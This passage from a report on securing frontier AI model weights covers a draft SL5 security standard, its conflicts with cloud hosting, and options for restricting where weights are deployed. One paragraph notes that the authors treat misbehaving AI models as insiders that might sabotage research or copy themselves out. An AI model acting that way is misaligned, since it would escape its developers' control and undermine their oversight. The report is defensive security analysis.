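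The draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They can also use infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The companies would need to start the slow parts now, because nobody can put up a shielded building or redesign a chip in six months. Version 0.1 therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare. It adds them to an existing US government catalogue of security controls, and later versions are meant to cover the rest.

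Its main demands are:

- An isolated network. Models are developed, trained and used on a network with no outside connections. It can span several sites, but every link between them needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.
- Weight enclaves. Each of these single-facility zones for systems that handle the weights has no direct network link to another. It runs only tested and signed code, and engineers can't write and run code there interactively. Experiments that the AI designs run outside the enclave.
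- Intelligence-grade buildings. The rooms follow the rules for US facilities that hold highly classified information, with continuous walls, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. Racks in the enclave need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.
- Vetted staff. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort or escort others, and even they may not be inside alone, because two authorised people must be present at all times. The company rechecks this tier every 13 months.
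- Tamper-protected accelerators. Each chip keeps its own keys, controls access to its own memory and refuses unsigned code. It should detect physical tampering and might respond by erasing its secrets.
- Encrypted links between chips. Data stays encrypted on the connections between accelerators, so that someone who taps a cable learns nothing.

Thiergart and colleagues also count misbehaving AI models as insiders that might sabotage research or copy themselves out. Many of the same barriers would help against such models, but this version has no measures designed specifically for them.

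### Where the draft conflicts with serving customers

The ban on outside connections is the clearest conflict, because a public service has to receive prompts from the internet and send back answers. The draft also treats prompts as outside data that might carry an attack, so they must wait in a separate staging area until automated screening clears them, and people review anything the screening flags. This process is practical for training documents but much less so for prompts, because customers are waiting for a reply.

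The staffing rules would change how a host works. In the invented inventory entry for neocloud D, 30 technicians could touch the machines. Each technician, and any visitor from the landlord or a repair firm, would have to pass the deepest vetting or have a vetted escort throughout every visit. An owner with ten hosts would need vetted people at all of them, day and night.

Moving weights would also be slow. Couriers would have to take every new model to each site, which would already need a suitable building and accelerators. An owner that uses four families of accelerator would need all four manufacturers to add the protections.

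Two of the requirements, encrypted links and tamper-protected chips, would be compatible with using many clouds. They would improve security at any site, and customers would not notice them.

Most of these conflicts arise because the draft is designed mainly for companies close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more to them for that internal work than for serving customers. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open problem whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. The draft allows inference for the company's own use but leaves out public services. A company could follow it for an unreleased research model while serving weaker models under other rules.

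### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in outside data, and whether long-distance links can withstand attack by a state even with two encryption devices in series. If the links can't, training one model across distant sites may be impractical.

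Several of the task force's open questions affect hosts. One is whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. An owner could fit a separate rack or room into a host's data centre, but requiring a separate building would rule out most existing sites. Another is whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time. The task force also asks how to screen staff who are not US citizens and how closely a company may monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

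The draft lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and the task force is unsure how much assurance this gives. At a rented site, the arrangement would be even weaker if the certifier worked for the host. The model owner should insist that either it or an outside assessor certify the site.

### A national sprint and a research agenda

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, argues that companies will not solve this alone, because a company bears only part of the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model and one that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that do not. He proposes that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year programme covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services. The shared services would include quarterly attack exercises led by US intelligence and military agencies.

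According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. He suggests starting with small government pilot sites that can run models but not train them. These would test the technology and could house a model whose dangers were discovered only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run with private partners, much like the US national laboratories. For a model owner with many hosts, the pilots are the most relevant part of the plan because they would show whether a highly secure site can run a service at a useful speed.

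*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with 14 participants. The experts ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important tasks, partnerships between government and industry sixth, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. RAND had called for much the same device two years earlier, and it still had to be designed and built.

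None of those three tasks is in the agenda's top ten for cost-effectiveness, a measure that compares importance with the effort needed and the work already under way. That list begins with a library of security guidance, specifications for attack exercises, and plans for responding to incidents. A model owner could use all of these soon, but none would stop a technician with the right equipment from attacking a server.

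The agenda has a declared conflict of interest. Three of its authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells attack exercises and security audits to AI companies. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper with this in mind. The people behind these sources also overlap a good deal. Nevo was also a senior author of the agenda, and two of Irregular's staff are listed in the draft standard's acknowledgments. The sources' agreement that SL5 needs new hardware and government help is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be.

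### Time and cost

Most published estimates are for SL5. The task force's goal is to reach it in 2028 or 2029, and Nevo estimates that full-scale secure sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. On its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force, considers it likely that AI will be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5, unless companies and governments change course.

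RAND gives staffing levels for SL3 and SL4 but no total price or timetable. SL3 needs a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. SL4 needs about 100 people or more, at least ten of whom have direct experience of capable state hackers. At $500,000 per person per year, a figure assumed for illustration, a team of 100 would cost $50 million a year. Anthropic's lease for the Anthropic Direct sites averages about $25 billion a year, 500 times as much. Salaries are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to SL4. Slower work, redesigned data centres and the limit on outgoing data would cost more.

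In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. She said this was her own assessment and that some companies were far behind. The estimate is more than 18 months old and describes the companies themselves rather than their hosts.

### Four ways to restrict where weights go

If an owner can't bring every host up to the security level it wants, it can change what it sends to each one. The table compares four options using reasoning and invented examples rather than published prices.

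| Option | Capacity | Delay | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fewer sites | Loses the dropped sites' machines until others replace them | Slightly slower replies for distant customers | Some customers lose a copy in their own country |
| Run only weaker models at less secure sites | Keeps every machine, but only secure sites can run the newest model | Queues for the newest model if secure sites fill up | Some clouds get each model months late |
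| Rent dedicated halls inside a host's data centre | Spare machines stand idle instead of serving the host's other customers | Building work before the hall opens | Little change, except in regions too small to justify a hall |
| Keep weights at the owner's sites and offer only an interface | The owner must find all the computing power itself | One more network trip per request | Excludes customers whose data must stay in their cloud or building |

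If each host has an independent 1% chance per year of losing the weights, going from ten hosts to four cuts the yearly chance of at least one loss from 9.6% to 3.9%. But if the ten provide equal capacity, the owner gives up 60% of its machines, and much of the capacity in recent deals will not be available until 2027 or later. An owner short of accelerators will find this the hardest option to adopt.

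Distance between a host and its customers adds only a small delay to each request. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a customer 8,000 kilometres away waits at least 80 milliseconds longer for a round trip. That is hardly noticeable in an answer that takes ten seconds to write, but an AI agent that makes 500 requests one after another would lose at least 40 seconds.

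Sending weaker models to less secure hosts keeps the most machines in use. The gap between closed and open models suggests how long to wait before sending a model to those hosts. If open-weight models catch up in about four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute found for hacking ability, a thief gains much less from a model of that age. The owner could keep each new model at its most secure sites for half a year and then send it to the others. It should check the gap for each dangerous ability separately, because open models may catch up in hacking sooner than in biology. Even an old model, if stolen, can expose architecture and methods that the owner still uses in its new ones.

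A dedicated hall comes closest to the boutique service that RAND thought might meet SL4's isolation requirements. The owner can post its own guards, control every outgoing cable and keep other companies' technicians out. However, machines sit idle when demand is low. If a hall needs 1,000 servers at the busiest hour but only 600 on average, 40% of its capacity goes unused, whereas a shared data centre could rent those servers to someone else. The owner could fill the quiet hours with research or training if that work meets the hall's security rules. The host also still controls the building around the hall, including the power supply and outer doors.

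Offering only an interface through a cloud keeps the weights off the host. Customers could still find the model in their usual cloud's catalogue and pay through the same bill, while the cloud forwarded their requests to the owner's site. Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs with Amazon's login and billing, shows that an owner can sell a model through a cloud without letting that cloud operate it. But many customers choose a managed service because their data stays inside the cloud's security boundary, and forwarding would send it outside. Forwarding would also not work for customers whose networks have no outside connection.

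The options can be combined by having a weaker model at each cloud answer routine requests and forward the hardest ones to the newest model at a secure site. If a tenth of requests needed the newest model and each took three times as much computing as a routine one, the secure sites would need a quarter of the total capacity. The owner would have to let customers switch forwarding off, because a bank that must keep its data in Europe can't have requests forwarded to a site in Ohio.
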